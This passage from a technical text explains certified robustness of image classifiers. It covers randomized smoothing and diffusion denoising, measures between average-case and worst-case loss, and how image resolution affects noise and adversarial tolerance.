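Sutton and colleagues criticise smoothing because finding even one error by random sampling can take exponentially many draws. But smoothing only has to show that errors in $f$ are rare at a chosen $\sigma$, which doesn't require finding one. If 100,000 draws all give the same class, $p_A$ is above 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and the guarantee holds within a radius of $3.8\sigma$. The number of draws limits this radius to a few multiples of $\sigma$, whatever the input dimension. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network $f$ may still have an adversarial image 0.09 away.

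Later methods clean the noisy image before classifying it, usually with a diffusion model. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise to the image, rescaling it to match a particular stage of the diffusion model's training, removing the noise with that model and passing the result to an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 and reached 71% guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of length up to 0.5, without training any new network.

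Denoising leaves traces that the classifier wasn't trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better guarantees on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after making the classifier robust to those traces. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) spreads the denoising over 20 steps instead of one.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that replaces most of the random draws with a calculation and runs nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 81.0% certified accuracy for perturbations with an $\ell_1$ norm of up to 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. However, these figures are only as reliable as the calculation's assumption that the network is linear near each image, whereas the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any network.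 The figures also cover a smaller set of perturbations than an $\ell_2$ guarantee of 3 would, because a perturbation's $\ell_1$ norm is never smaller than its $\ell_2$ norm.

### Measures between average and worst case

A noise error rate averages over perturbations, and the adversarial distance depends on the single worst one. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*, defined a family of measures that runs from one to the other. For a loss $J$ and random perturbations $n$, they compute

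$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[J(x+n)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}.$$

This measure equals the average loss when $q = 1$ and approaches the worst loss as $q$ grows. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the measure is $\mu^{1/q}$. In the earlier example with $r/\sigma = 4$, it rises from 0.00003 at $q = 1$ to 0.35 at $q = 10$ and 0.90 at $q = 100$.

A large $q$ gives rare errors more weight but doesn't make them easier to find. If 2,000 ordinary draws contain no error, the estimate is zero for every $q$. Rice and colleagues therefore used a sampling method that favors high-loss perturbations, which makes the procedure more like an attack.

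Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead allow a small share $\rho$ of perturbations to cause errors. A network passes on an image if its noise error rate is at most $\rho$, and training concentrates on the worst share of the draws. For a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, $\rho = 1\%$ requires the image to be at least $2.33\sigma$ from the boundary. This standard is sensible for camera noise, which isn't chosen to cause errors, but an attacker can still use the remaining 1% of perturbations.

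### Image size and the two tolerances

The 2026 measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show how a noise test can mislead when image size changes. The researchers ran no noise tests, but the flat-boundary formula gives a rough estimate of what the results would be. The table applies it to four of their ordinarily trained ResNet-50s, each trained for one task at one image size. Two sort photographs of food into 30 dishes, and two sort AI-generated pictures by the program that made them. The table lists the perturbation lengths needed to fool each network on 90% of the images, and the last column gives the predicted error rate at that distance for noise with $\sigma = 0.3$.

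| Task and image width | Adversarial length | Typical change per value (grey levels) | Predicted noise errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 64 pixels | 0.41 | 0.94 | 9% |
| Food, 400 pixels | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.1% |
| AI-generated, 64 pixels | 0.29 | 0.67 | 17% |
| AI-generated, 400 pixels | 0.16 | 0.06 | 30% |

On the food photographs, the larger images should look much safer than the smaller ones in a noise test, even though an attacker needs to change each value only about a third as much. On the AI-generated pictures, both measures get worse as the images get larger. Whether a noise test shows the effect of image size depends on whether the total length of the adversarial perturbation grows or shrinks with image size, which differs between tasks.

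Larger images can also take more noise before their content disappears. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise per value. Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing can therefore use a larger $\sigma$ at higher resolution. In the best case, $\sigma$ and the guaranteed length would both grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and the guaranteed change per pixel would stay the same. From the 64-pixel food classifier to the 400-pixel one, the adversarial length grew by a factor of only 2.2, while $\sqrt{d}$ grew by a factor of 6.25.
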